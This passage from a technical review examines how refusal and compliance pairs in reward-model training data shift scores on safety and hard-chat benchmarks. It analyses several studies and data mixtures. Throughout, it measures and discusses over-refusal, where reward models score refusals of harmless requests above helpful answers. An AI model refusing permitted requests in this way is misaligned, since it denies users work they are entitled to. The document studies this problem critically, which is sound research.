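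On ordinary chat, beta got 13 more of the 358 items right, a difference of about two standard errors assuming the two scores are independent. The difference is in the direction expected from a trade-off, but one pair of models is weak evidence.

Chat Hard changed by only one item out of 456 because gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Beta gained seven natural items and six in the largest adversarial group, but lost eight and six in the two groups where GPT-4 helped write the misleading material. Results for groups this small shift easily by chance. Any consistent effect of removing refusals on hard comparisons was too small to detect here.

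Lambert and colleagues don't report how many pairs the filter removed or how often the refusal was the chosen answer in those pairs, though the drop in the should-refuse score suggests that it usually was. UltraFeedback is also a general chat data set, so removing its incidental refusals may not have the opposite effect of adding pairs about bombs and poisons.

The remaining UltraFeedback data seems to lean away from safety. Its raw ratings cover helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, and a popular version reduces them to one chosen and one rejected answer per prompt. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) rescored 500 random pairs from that version. Two general reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-8B and ArmoRM, matched the labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs. The part of ArmoRM that scores only safety, which was trained on a separate safety data set, BeaverTails, matched them on 45.2%.

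*Helpful or Safe?* takes this as a sign that the labels contain a particular compromise between helpfulness and safety. The result fits that interpretation, but 45.2% is only 4.8 points below chance ($p = 0.033$), so the safety scores are closer to being unrelated to the labels than to being opposed to them. A random sample of UltraFeedback also includes many prompts that have little to do with safety. On those prompts, safety scores might simply be lower for longer answers, which contain more to object to.

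ArmoRM scores each answer on several attributes, including helpfulness and safety, then combines the scores with weights that depend on the prompt. Its safety score therefore need not count for much when someone asks for a recipe. This may help explain why it did well on both halves of the safety table, although its base model and training data also differ from those of the other reward models.

### A trade-off among the top ten

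Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported a more general tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. They tested 19 reward models on *RMB*, a benchmark built mostly from real users' prompts, with 37 scenarios for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness. They ranked the top ten models on each goal and found a correlation of −0.57 between the two rankings. They concluded that it is hard for a reward model to be competitive at both.

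Their example is a pair of reward models, Starling-RM-34B and Eurus-RM-7b. Starling was the best on harmlessness among those that output a score directly but only moderate on helpfulness, and Eurus was the reverse. RewardBench results partly support this. Starling got 84.7% of the should-refuse items right and Eurus 74.5%, while Eurus led on Chat Hard by 65.6% to 57.2%. But both got about 94% of the should-respond items right, so Starling's higher accuracy on should-refuse items did not come with a preference for over-refusal.

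The correlation is not robust. With ten models, it would have to reach about −0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, and it also depends on the scoring method. RMB has a pairwise test and a harder best-of-N test, in which the preferred answer must outscore every other answer in a list. Ranking the same ten models by the average of their two reported scores gives a correlation of about −0.2, while the best-of-N scores alone give −0.67 and the pairwise scores alone give +0.08.

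Across all 19 models, average helpfulness and harmlessness scores have a correlation of +0.67. Among the top ten the correlation is negative, as expected when models are selected by their total score. A model that is mediocre on harmlessness can reach the top ten only by being very good on helpfulness, and vice versa, so the selection creates a negative correlation even if there is none in the full group.

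Six of the ten were language models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that Zhou and colleagues prompted to act as judges. Some gave neutral verdicts on harmful material because of their own safety policies. This lowers their harmlessness scores, but it does not reflect a trade-off in reward model training.

### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues list 21 leading models on RewardBench 2, all from 2025 or earlier. The category to compare with Safety is Focus, which they designed to improve on Chat Hard.

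| Model | Safety | Focus | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 98.4 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 96.9 | 91.7 | 76.7 | 37.5 | 67.2 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 96.4 | 90.3 | 74.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 88.4 | 86.5 | 81.3 | 41.9 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a judge | 88.1 | 80.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 |

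The model with the highest overall score also has the highest Focus score and is within 0.2 points of the highest Safety score. Across all 21 models, Safety correlates positively with Focus (+0.52) and hardly at all with Factuality. Its correlations with precise instruction following (−0.19) and maths (−0.22) are negative but could easily be due to chance. Without the six language models that acted as judges, the correlation with Focus falls to +0.35, which still does not indicate a trade-off.

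The top models don't visibly give up hard chat accuracy for safety. RewardBench 2 doesn't measure whether they give up accuracy on safe requests.

### Why a leaderboard can hide a trade-off

Released models differ in starting model, size, data and training method, and some of these differences move every score in the same direction. Lambert and colleagues tested three sizes of Tülu 2, a family of DPO chat models, with the data held fixed. From 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, the should-refuse score rose from 68.4% to 81.4% and the Chat Hard score from 56.1% to 60.5%. Pooling models of different sizes will therefore make safety appear to rise with accuracy on hard comparisons, regardless of how refusal data affects either one.

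The starting model matters as much. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from seven different 7- or 8-billion-parameter models on the same mixture of preference data, and reported the best run for each. Safety ranged from 79.8% to 89.8% and Focus from 80.8% to 90.7%, with a correlation of +0.93 between them. If extra refusal pairs lower Focus by 3 points but a better starting model raises it by 6, the new release will score higher than the old one on both Safety and Focus, and comparing the two won't reveal the 3-point loss.

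Selection may also hide the trade-off among released models, because developers can check benchmark scores before release. A model that gained 5 points on Safety but lost 5 on Chat Hard may never be released, or may be released only after its developers have adjusted the data to repair the loss. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench agreed less closely for outside models than for models they had trained themselves, and they suggest that some developers may have tuned their models to the first version.

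## Experiments that change a reward model's training data

Released reward models differ in too many ways at once, so experiments that keep the starting model fixed and change the training data give better evidence. An ideal experiment would double, triple and quadruple the number of refusal pairs, keep everything else the same, and report accuracy on should-refuse items, should-respond items and Chat Hard at each step. Nobody seems to have published one. The existing experiments either swap whole data sets in and out or vary the amount of safety data without reporting all three scores.

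### Helpful data, harmless data or both

Tanwar and Atanasova ran the fullest of these experiments. They trained 54 reward models, using three random seeds for each combination of six starting models and three choices of data (helpful, harmless or both). The starting models, three from the GPT-2 family and three from SmolLM2, have at most 1.7 billion parameters. The data was HH-RLHF, the public release of Bai and colleagues' comparisons.

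To collect the harmlessness data, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers try to provoke an assistant into bad behaviour and pick the more harmful of two replies at each turn. The other reply became the chosen answer whether or not it was a refusal, so the data does not consist only of refusal pairs. They came to see this labelling method as a problem, because a model can learn from the labels what to avoid but not what a really good reply to a dangerous request looks like.

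The table below gives averages over the 18 reward models of each kind, with the subsets weighted by RewardBench's item counts.

| | Helpful data only | Both | Harmless data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should-refuse | 10.6 | 61.9 | 95.4 |
| Should-respond | 91.4 | 63.9 | 5.8 |
| Safety | 37.9 | 62.6 | 65.1 |
| Chat | 84.2 | 82.3 | 27.3 |
| Chat Hard | 36.4 | 35.1 | 61.8 |

The harmless-only models have the highest Safety score, 65.1%, although they get only about one in 17 of the should-respond items right. A rule that always preferred the refusal would score slightly higher, at 66.2%. The harmless-only models lead the mixed models by 2.5 points, but would have led by 11.7 with the swapped item counts that the RewardBench leaderboard used until September 2024. Their lead is even larger in RewardBench 2's Safety category (69.7% to 33.4%), which apparently has no items where compliance is correct.

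XSTest gives a fairer comparison because it includes both requests that a model should refuse and requests that it should answer. The harmless-only models get 98.67% of the should-refuse items and 5.76% of the should-respond items right. The helpful-only models get 11.51% and 91.36%, and the mixed models get 86.08% and 63.91%. Averaging the two scores gives 52% for harmless-only, 51% for helpful-only and 75% for mixed. Random guessing would average 50%, so the harmless-only and helpful-only models barely distinguish the two kinds of request.

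This matters for Tanwar and Atanasova's main conclusion, that training on both objectives makes them interfere with each other. Mixed models score below the better specialist on most subsets. But on the safety subsets, the specialist often scores higher because it gives nearly the same verdict every time. A model whose verdicts have begun to depend on the request will score lower than that specialist on the half of the safety subsets where the specialist's usual verdict is correct.

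There is still some real interference, and it shrinks as the SmolLM2 models get larger. On held-out HH-RLHF comparisons, the mixed model with 135 million parameters scored about 6 points below the average of its two specialists. The gap was 4 points at 360 million parameters and 1 point at 1.7 billion. (The GPT-2 models don't show such a neat trend.) The mixed SmolLM2 models also got better at refusals without getting worse at safe requests:

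| Mixed SmolLM2 model | XSTest should-refuse | XSTest should-respond | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million parameters | 69.7 | 66.1 | 52.4 |
| 360 million | 89.6 | 67.3 | 64.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 98.1 | 68.1 | 73.2 |

The largest mixed model scores 73.2% on Safety, compared with 66.1% for its harmless-only counterpart. The harmless-only version scores higher for the other five base models, so the reversal in the averages may well be limited to very small models.

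### Adding harmless data to helpful data

Developers don't normally train on safety data alone. Comparing the helpful-only models with the mixed ones is closer to what they do, because the mixed models are trained on the same helpfulness pairs plus harmlessness pairs. The added pairs make up roughly a quarter of the mixture, since Bai and colleagues' base data has about 42,000 harmlessness comparisons and Tanwar and Atanasova's full training set has 161,000 pairs.

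That step raised should-refuse accuracy by 51 points and lowered should-respond accuracy by 27 points. HH-RLHF has no section devoted to safe requests that sound alarming, so it doesn't directly train a reward model to score answers to such requests above refusals.

The Chat Hard score fell by 1.3 points, or six items out of 456. It fell for five of the six base models, including the largest, which went from 45.5% to 43.5%. This is about the best evidence for the usual complaint, but it is weak. The models were all tested on the same 456 items, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be on new items. Around 70% of the loss also comes from LLMBar's 100 natural comparisons, while accuracy on the adversarial ones barely changed (25.4% to 24.8%).

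### Why harmless data alone scores well on Chat Hard

Tanwar and Atanasova attribute the 61.8% for harmless-only models to robustness against misleading answers, but the training may instead have reversed the usual preference for text that looks helpful.

Results on the ordinary chat items can distinguish between these two interpretations, because a model that was robust to deception should still score at least 50% on items that aren't designed to deceive it.

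| Subset | Helpful data only | Harmless data only |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval Hard | 95.61 | 15.85 |
| AlpacaEval Easy | 87.39 | 17.83 |
| LLMBar natural | 61.39 | 44.44 |
| LLMBar adversarial: reply to a similar instruction | 23.47 | 74.25 |
| LLMBar adversarial: reply to an instruction GPT-4 wrote | 22.77 | 64.67 |
| LLMBar adversarial: bad answer GPT-4 wrote | 40.66 | 63.71 |
| LLMBar adversarial: built by hand | 20.65 | 65.46 |

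AlpacaEval Hard is an easy test despite its name. It pairs answers from Tülu 2 70B, a capable chat model, with answers from the older davinci-003. The harmless-only models score the davinci-003 answer higher 84% of the time.

When scores in one column are high, those in the other are usually low. If the two kinds of model always chose opposite answers, their scores would add up to 100 on every subset. On the 11 subsets that make up Chat and Chat Hard, the sums range from 86 to 117, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is −0.95. This pattern is easy to explain if one kind of model rewards roughly the same surface features that the other penalizes, but hard to explain as skill at spotting deception.

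The reversal may have come from how Bai and colleagues collected the data. When someone asks for help with a crime, the more detailed and obliging reply is usually the more harmful one, so it is usually the one rejected. Their own reward models showed the same pattern, scoring far below chance on helpfulness comparisons after training on harmlessness data alone, and on harmlessness comparisons after training on helpfulness data alone.

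One result fits Tanwar and Atanasova's reading better. On RewardBench 2's Factuality category, where guessing gets 25%, harmless-only models scored 32.5% and helpful-only models 27.7%. Both scores are above chance, so a simple reversal doesn't explain the result, and harmlessness training may teach models a little about errors. But 32.5% is a poor score, and it doesn't make up for failing most ordinary chat comparisons.

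### Retention, ablation and patching

Tanwar and Atanasova also tried to find out how the two objectives interact in a mixed model. They first measured what they call behavioural retention. If $C_H$, $C_S$ and $C_{HS}$ are the sets of items that the helpful-only, harmless-only and mixed models get right, then

$$\text{Retention} = \frac{|C_{HS} \cap (C_H \cup C_S)|}{|C_H \cup C_S|}.$$

The share of items that both the mixed model and at least one specialist got right averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks. It was 0.96 on AlpacaEval Hard but only 0.24 on the largest adversarial group in LLMBar. Tanwar and Atanasova interpret the low LLMBar score as the loss of a more delicate ability during joint training.

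When the specialists disagree on almost every item in a subset, one of them is right on nearly all of it, so the denominator covers nearly the whole subset and retention is close to the mixed model's plain accuracy. On all 17 RewardBench subsets tested, the two are within 7 points of each other. The 0.24 therefore mostly reflects the tendency of mixed models, like helpful-only ones, to score polished wrong answers above correct ones, rather than a fading skill.

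The next experiment used ablation, which means switching off part of a network to see what changes. The researchers averaged each neuron's activation over the data for one objective, then set the activations of the top 10% of neurons to zero while the reward model scored answers. In the harmless-only models, this lowered XSTest should-refuse accuracy from 98.7% to 71.2% and raised should-respond accuracy from 5.8% to 32.8%. Accuracy on the largest adversarial group fell from 74.3% to 62.3%, while accuracy on AlpacaEval Hard rose from 15.9% to 34.3%.

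Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that these neurons promote one objective and suppress the other. The neurons clearly matter to the model's scores, since zeroing randomly chosen neurons did less damage, but it is less clear whether they actively suppress anything. Ablating them moved all four figures towards 50% and shrank the gaps between scores, and both changes would fit if the ablation had just made the scores noisier.

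About half of the neurons that mattered to one specialist also mattered to the other, compared with 30% for random draws matched layer by layer. Zeroing the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered performance by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Zeroing the neurons that mattered to only one specialist lowered it by at most 1.2 points. However, neurons with high activations everywhere may simply be ones that the whole network depends on, which could also explain these results.

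Activation patching is a better test. Tanwar and Atanasova copied the shared neurons' activations from each of the two specialists in turn into the mixed model and recorded whether accuracy on each task rose or fell. A task scored +1 if both patches moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect. On harmlessness tasks the average was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for random neurons. So the shared neurons seem to carry conflicting signals about refusals, as one would expect if a small network had to reuse limited capacity.

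On helpfulness tasks, however, the average was −0.04, compared with +0.09 for random neurons. An effect this close to zero gives little reason to think that the conflict over refusals extends to hard chat comparisons.

### Changing the amount of safety data

One experiment varied the share of safety examples in supervised fine-tuning, where a language model learns from example answers, rather than in reward model training. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that larger shares made two 7-billion-parameter models safer but gradually less useful, and that very high shares brought almost no further safety.

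The closest reward model experiment to giving refusal data more weight is still one by Bai and colleagues from 2022. They fixed the training set at 42,000 comparisons and raised the harmlessness share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. Small models' accuracy had a distinct peak in the middle of this range, so it depended a good deal on the exact mix. Large models' average accuracy changed steeply near the two ends but much less in between, so they apparently need some data of each kind, but beyond that the proportions matter less. Bai and colleagues suggest that large models may be better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones and scoring each kind accordingly.

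They also mixed in comparisons of summaries, which served as something like a control for dilution. Their large reward models did as well on both tasks as models trained on either one alone.

These sweeps predate RewardBench. Bai and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, so their results can't show how often a reward model trained with a given share of harmlessness data would score a refusal above a helpful answer to safe requests that sound alarming.

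Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models on increasingly large samples from four public preference data sets and tested them on RewardBench. In its Safety category, models trained on 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a data set built around safety, scored higher than models trained on 140,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. Adding more pairs from the same data set often didn't help and sometimes hurt, which is compatible with the log-ratio formula.

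A reward model's accuracy can stay high even when its reward margins shrink. To test label noise, Shen and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 30% of the pairs. Most of their reward models kept more than 90% of their peak accuracy, but the predicted probabilities clustered around 0.5, so the margins had shrunk.

*SAFER* (2025) instead removed preference pairs that looked mislabelled or unhelpful for safety. It identified them with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into more interpretable features. It tested removing 2% to 10% of the data, and removing 4% gave the highest Safety scores, 94.2% for a 1-billion-parameter model and 96.5% for a 3-billion-parameter one. The choice of pairs can evidently matter as much as their number. *SAFER* reports results for Safety and ordinary chat but not for Chat Hard.

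### Three thousand safety pairs

The cleanest comparison comes from *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* (2024), which introduced the reward model Eurus-RM-7B. Its training set had about 800,000 pairs on reasoning and general chat, plus 3,000 from a safety data set called UltraSafety. The developers also trained a version without the 3,000 safety pairs.

| RewardBench category | Without safety pairs | With safety pairs |
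|---|---|---|
| Safety | 67.7 | 80.7 |
| Chat Hard | 66.2 | 65.3 |
| Chat | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| Reasoning | 81.7 | 87.0 |

Safety pairs made up less than 0.4% of the data but raised Safety by 13 points, which is consistent with the idea that a small amount of safety data can determine how a reward model treats refusals. Chat Hard fell by 0.9 points, or about four items, which could easily be noise. Reasoning rose by 5.3 points, which is hard to explain as an effect of safety pairs on judging mathematics or code, so the two versions probably differ partly by chance. Removing either term from the loss function changed Chat Hard by 5 to 7 points, far more than the safety pairs did.

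The comparison doesn't split Safety into should-refuse and should-respond items. But when Lambert and colleagues tested the finished model, it got about 94% of the should-respond items right. So the safety pairs can have lowered its score on those items by at most about 6 points, much less than the 27-point drop in Tanwar and Atanasova's small models.

Other comparisons change too much at once to isolate the effect of safety data. The second data mixture in *RLHF Workflow* (2024) adds safety pairs, but also mathematics and code pairs. *Think Twice* (2025) reports that dropping the Skywork data, its only source of safety pairs, lowered the RMB score by 5.0 points, and concludes that safety training is essential. But three-quarters of RMB's scenarios are about helpfulness, and some of the Skywork data isn't about safety, so the drop may have been in helpfulness or come from losing the other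 data.

### The Tulu and Skywork mixtures

Malik and colleagues compared two of these larger mixtures while building RewardBench 2. The Tulu mixture has 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o judged. The Skywork mixture has 80,000 pairs that its developers selected from existing data sets to do well on reward model benchmarks. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on each mixture and on both together, and listed the best run for every combination of data and starting model. Averaged over five starting models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the scores are:

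| Training data | Safety | Focus | Factuality | All six categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 81.9 | 73.7 | 72.8 | 64.2 |
| Skywork | 88.7 | 89.0 | 61.9 | 66.6 |
| Both | 86.3 | 86.3 | 74.8 | 70.3 |

With all five starting models, the Skywork data beat the Tulu data by 5 to 9 points on Safety and by 7 to 22 on Focus, the successor to Chat Hard, but lost by 9 to 13 points on Factuality. Combining the two datasets gave the best overall average for every model. Compared with the Skywork data alone, the combined data scored 2 or 3 points lower on Safety and Focus and 13 points higher on Factuality.

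The same thing happened when training started from a larger, 70-billion-parameter Tulu model. Adding the Skywork pairs to the Tulu pairs raised Safety from 83.1% to 86.9%, Focus from 63.2% to 77.8%, and Factuality slightly.

A developer can therefore choose data that improves both safety and hard chat comparisons. These results don't show that the safety pairs improved Focus, because the two mixtures differ in size, sources and labelling. Skywork's other pairs may have raised Focus by more than its safety pairs lowered it. Any trade-off in these results is between Factuality and the other two categories.

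The training schedule can also produce what looks like a trade-off. Malik and colleagues varied the number of passes over the Skywork data, starting from one of the Tulu models. Going from one pass to two raised Focus from 82.6% to 93.7% and lowered Safety from 91.1% to 88.0%. A third pass lowered Focus to 88.7% and raised Safety to 90.9%. (The column headings for these scores are out of order in the paper, but the columns can be identified by matching the two-pass scores to the main results.) All three runs used the same training pairs, so a drop of a few points in one category after a change of data may have little to do with the data.

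## How developers choose and pair safety data

A developer who adds safety data has to choose the requests, find a better and a worse answer to each, and decide which pairs to keep. Any of these choices can change the balance between refusal pairs and compliance pairs, even if the developer never sets a ratio. Meta partly worked around this problem by training a separate safety reward model for Llama 2, and OpenAI did so by correcting its human data and adding rule-based rewards. Developers who put safety pairs into one general mixture have to get the balance right in the data.

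### Skywork-Reward and its filters

Skywork AI's 2024 data mixture is old, but many later reward models derive from it. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes 81,973 preference pairs, of which 6,709 (8.2%) come from the safety data set WildGuardMix. WildGuardMix labels each prompt as harmful or benign and each answer as a refusal or compliance, so the developers could build both pairs that favor refusing harmful requests, such as how to make a bomb, and pairs that favor answering benign ones, such as how to make a cake.

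The developers dropped requests like these because an early version of the reward model, trained on the other data sets, already ranked most of them correctly. They kept the adversarial prompts, which an automated method had built from benign and harmful requests to be more challenging.

Training on the whole adversarial subset lowered general preference accuracy by more than it raised safety accuracy on the developers' internal validation set. Developers rarely state the trade-off this directly, although these developers gave no figures. Refusal pairs alone can't be the cause, because the subset also included compliance pairs from benign adversarial prompts.

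Liu, Zeng and colleagues solved this by keeping only the adversarial pairs that the previous version had ranked correctly. Safety scores still rose, with a negligible effect on everything else. The Bradley-Terry loss suggests why it could work to discard hard pairs the model gets wrong, even after discarding easy pairs it gets right. A pair with margin $m$ pushes the two scores apart with a force proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.12 at a margin of +2 and 0.88 at −2. The misranked pair therefore pushes about seven times as hard as the correctly ranked one, and some misranked pairs are probably mislabeled.

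The filter keeps only correctly ranked pairs, so it can discard useful ones. In the earlier example with 1,000 refusal pairs, 500 compliance pairs and an imperfect cue for harm, it would keep 950 refusal pairs on prompts that look harmful and 300 compliance pairs on prompts that look benign. It would discard the 200 compliance pairs on safe requests that look harmful, which are the ones that could correct over-refusal. The cue would match the label in every remaining pair, so training would make the reward model rely more on the cue, even though it is still wrong about 40% of the safe requests.

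However, when Wang and colleagues searched the decontaminated version of the finished mixture for stock phrases, they found about 1.5 compliance pairs for every refusal pair. The Llama-based reward model trained on that version gets 96.4% of RewardBench's should-respond items right.

The developers also cut Magpie, a collection of synthetic chat, maths and coding pairs, from about 93% of the original 378,000 pairs to 73% of the final set.

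| Starting model and data | Safety | Chat Hard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 378,000 pairs | 91.5 | 84.5 | 94.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, final set | 90.6 | 87.3 | 95.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B, 378,000 pairs | 91.9 | 87.5 | 94.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B, final set | 92.0 | 91.4 | 95.8 |

Safety hardly changed, as one would expect if the balance between the two kinds of pair matters more than their share of the data. However, the comparison is confounded because the WildGuardMix filter took effect at the same time. The rise in Chat Hard probably came more from OffsetBias, a set of 8,504 pairs in which the rejected answer is well written but contains a specific error. Those pairs closely resemble the adversarial items in Chat Hard, and their share of the data also rose.

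A trade-off can appear even when the data stays the same. When the developers replaced the Bradley-Terry loss with a cross-entropy loss that labels each answer good or bad on its own, the Gemma model's Safety score rose from 92.0% to 94.0%. But its Chat Hard score fell from 91.4% to 87.3%, and its Chat score fell from 95.8% to 74.9%.

### What the second version changed

The next year, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) looked for pairs that their reward model got wrong. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, they collected 40 million pairs from public sources and trained on 26 million of them. In each of eight rounds, they tested the current reward model on pairs with human-verified labels. For every pair it misranked, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unverified pool. For a pair it ranked correctly with probability $p$, they retrieved $\lceil 8(1-p) \rceil$, which is one pair at $p=0.95$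 and four at $p=0.6$. Several language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples.

Hard pairs thus returned to the training set, but with checked labels. The retrieval rule has no quota for refusals, so the balance between refusal and compliance pairs depends on the reward model's mistakes. If the model scores refusals too highly on safe requests, the search should retrieve more such requests, and correct labels would mark compliance as the better response.

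This only works if the human-verified set contains the kind of safe requests that the model misjudges. Those requests may have been scarce in the early rounds, because the process started from the 2024 mixture, whose filter had removed misranked adversarial pairs.

### Nemotron 3 Nano and two styles of refusal

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes the safety data for the reward model used to train a language model released in December 2025. NVIDIA deliberately included compliance pairs in this data. It took harmful prompts from content-safety and jailbreak data sets and balanced them with safe prompts from one of the same sources.

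For a harmful prompt, the chosen answer is a safe one, written under instructions that encourage a suitable style of refusal. For example, the answer to a prompt about self-harm mentions suicide prevention helplines. The rejected answer is harmful text, which the developers obtained by using jailbreak templates or by prompting models directly and searching the output with a safety classifier. For a safe prompt, the chosen answer is an ordinary reply that passes the classifier, and the rejected answer is an over-refusal, made by wrapping the prompt in a template that produces refusals. Five open models wrote the candidate answers, and the developers picked one pair per prompt at random.

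With one pair per prompt, the ratio of refusal pairs to compliance pairs is roughly the ratio of harmful to safe prompts. NVIDIA does not report this ratio in its description of the preference data, and the table of final results has no over-refusal test, so it is hard to judge how well the balancing worked.

The balance could matter more here than in a Bradley-Terry model. NVIDIA's reward model is a 235-billion-parameter language model that reasons about two answers, rates each from 1 to 5 and then ranks the pair from 1 to 6. Training penalises the absolute difference between its numbers and the labels. Suppose it can't tell whether a group of requests is harmful, and a fraction $q$ of the labels in that group have value $a$, favouring the refusal, while the rest have value $b$. The best single prediction $P$ minimises

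$$q\,|P-a| + (1-q)\,|P-b|,$$

and the minimum is at whichever label is more common. With 51% of the labels favouring refusal, the model should predict the full refusal label every time, whereas a Bradley-Terry model would learn a margin of only $\ln(51/49) = 0.04$. A large model that reasons before it scores should find few requests this ambiguous, but on those few, a small imbalance could produce a confident verdict.

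Template refusals bring a different hazard, because they are easy to spot. The refusals that win in this data come from one process and the refusals that lose come from another. A reward model could rank every safety pair correctly without reading the request at all, just by learning

$$r(\text{tactful refusal}) > r(\text{compliant answer}) > r(\text{template refusal}).$$

The reward model would then score a tactful refusal of a harmless question above a good answer. Nobody has shown that NVIDIA's model does this, and a smaller reward model would be more likely to. The usual benchmarks might well not detect the problem, because many of the over-refusals in them are just as uniform.

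A developer could remove the shortcut by using the same tactful refusals as preferred answers to harmful requests and as rejected answers to similar safe ones. Skywork's pairs are probably closer to this, since the WildGuardMix answers came from the same pool of eight models.

### Letting safety rules label the pairs

Another approach leaves the choice between refusing and answering to a list of rules. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, had GPT-4 write 400 safety rules and kept 100 that overlapped as little as possible. Llama 3 70B judges whether an answer follows rule $u_i$, and the rating $\psi_i$ is its probability of "yes" minus its probability of "no". For two answers to prompt $x$, the method picks the five rules with the highest values of

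$$\big|\psi_i(x,y_A) - \psi_i(x,y_B)\big| + \gamma\,\mathrm{sim}(x,u_i),$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how closely the rule's topic matches the prompt and $\gamma = 2$. The answer with the higher average rating on those five rules becomes the chosen one. Rating both answers on all 100 rules would take 200 judgements per pair, so the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict which five rules to use.

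They prove that choosing the rules on which the two replies' ratings differ most gives the most information about the true preference. The proof assumes that a rule is more reliable when the ratings are further apart, but one of their examples casts doubt on that. In that example, a user asks the assistant to talk like Chandler, the sarcastic character from *Friends*. The selected rules concern politeness, judgemental language and suitability for children, so the milder reply scores higher than the sarcastic one, even though the user asked for Chandler's manner.

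A few of the 100 rules reward usefulness, but none of them requires answering a harmless request. Many are prohibitions, such as not promoting hacking or illegal drug use, and a refusal easily satisfies those. The labels are therefore likely to lean towards refusal.

Li and colleagues further trained the Llama-based Skywork reward model on about 1,000 pairs labelled in this way. The table pools the four should-refuse subsets by item count.

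| Passes over the pairs | Should-refuse | Should-respond | Safety | Chat Hard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 90.8 | 96.4 | 92.7 | 87.9 | 96.6 |
| 1 | 95.1 | 94.0 | 94.7 | – | – |
| 2 | 96.1 | 93.2 | 95.1 | 89.0 | 92.2 |
| 3 | 96.7 | 91.6 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 95.3 |
| 4 | 96.1 | 90.0 | 94.1 | – | – |

(The paper prints 94.5 for Safety after four passes, but its subset scores give 94.1.)

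Should-respond accuracy falls with every pass, by 16 items in total. The Chat Hard score is five items above its starting point after two passes but 11 below it after three. After two passes, the reward model gets 26 more should-refuse items right, and 19 of these are in Do Not Answer, where the better answer need not be a refusal. Some of the gain may therefore come from better recognition of harmful content rather than a stronger preference for refusals.

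The loss on safe requests also occurred with two other starting models. Should-respond accuracy fell from 97.2% to 94.0% with an earlier Skywork model and from 89.6% to 85.4% with an unrelated model.

The best evidence comes from a test that changed only the labels and kept the same answers. The researchers relabelled samples of HH-RLHF using their rules and compared the resulting reward models with ones trained on the original human labels. With 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 pairs, the rule labels lowered should-respond accuracy by 4.2, 5.0 and 4.4 points and raised Safety by 1.2, 1.0 and 2.5 points. Each figure averages only two runs, but the direction is the same at all three sizes. A developer can therefore shift a reward model towards refusal without adding refusals to the data.

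### Safe requests that resemble harmful ones

How much a compliance pair helps may depend heavily on the request it contains. The best evidence comes from *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, which trained policies rather than reward models, so it supports the idea only by analogy.

The method uses GPT-4o to rewrite the harmful requests used in safety training, removing the harmful intent from each one and keeping the harmless details. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents becomes a question about how to open one and retrieve documents legally. The researchers then trained models to refuse the harmful requests and answer harmless ones, which were either 248 of these rewritten requests or about 22,000 generic instructions from the Alpaca data set.

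| Llama 3, uncensored version | Before safety training | With generic requests | With matched requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Supervised fine-tuning* | | | |
| Refuses Koala (ordinary requests) | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| Refuses GSM8K (school maths) | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Refuses OR-Bench Hard (safe but alarming) | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Complies with SorryBench (harmful) | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |
| *Reinforcement learning* | | | |
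| Refuses Koala | 5.0 | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| Refuses GSM8K | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Refuses OR-Bench Hard | 16.8 | 98.5 | 57.1 |
| Complies with SorryBench | 85.7 | 8.2 | 25.3 |

A model trained on 22,000 ordinary instructions refused 96% of school maths problems, which is strange. Something else may have gone wrong in that run, which would exaggerate the benefit of matching. The reinforcement learning runs look like a fairer comparison because neither model refuses maths. In those runs, matched requests still cut refusals on OR-Bench Hard by 41 points, but compliance with harmful requests tripled. Over-refusal also stayed far above its level before safety training.

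The similarity has to be close. When GPT-4o rewrote the matched requests so that each could lose one detail, the fine-tuned model's refusal rate on Koala rose from 21.1% to 54.6%, nearly as high as with generic instructions. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 8.0% to 3.5%. (A keyword search counted the refusals, so it may have missed some partial ones.)

If reward models behave in the same way, cake recipes and other easy compliance pairs will do little to teach them to prefer answers to safe requests that sound dangerous. Skywork's filter would be a poor fit because it keeps a safe request only if the reward model already prefers the answer. NVIDIA's safe prompts may be more useful because they come from the same data set as some of the harmful ones, but a shared source doesn't guarantee that the prompts match this closely.

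### Choosing a mixture by its benchmark scores

Developers usually make these choices by training several versions and comparing them on a benchmark. The winner's score is partly luck. If ten versions are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 1 point, the highest scorer will on average appear about 1.5 points better than it is.

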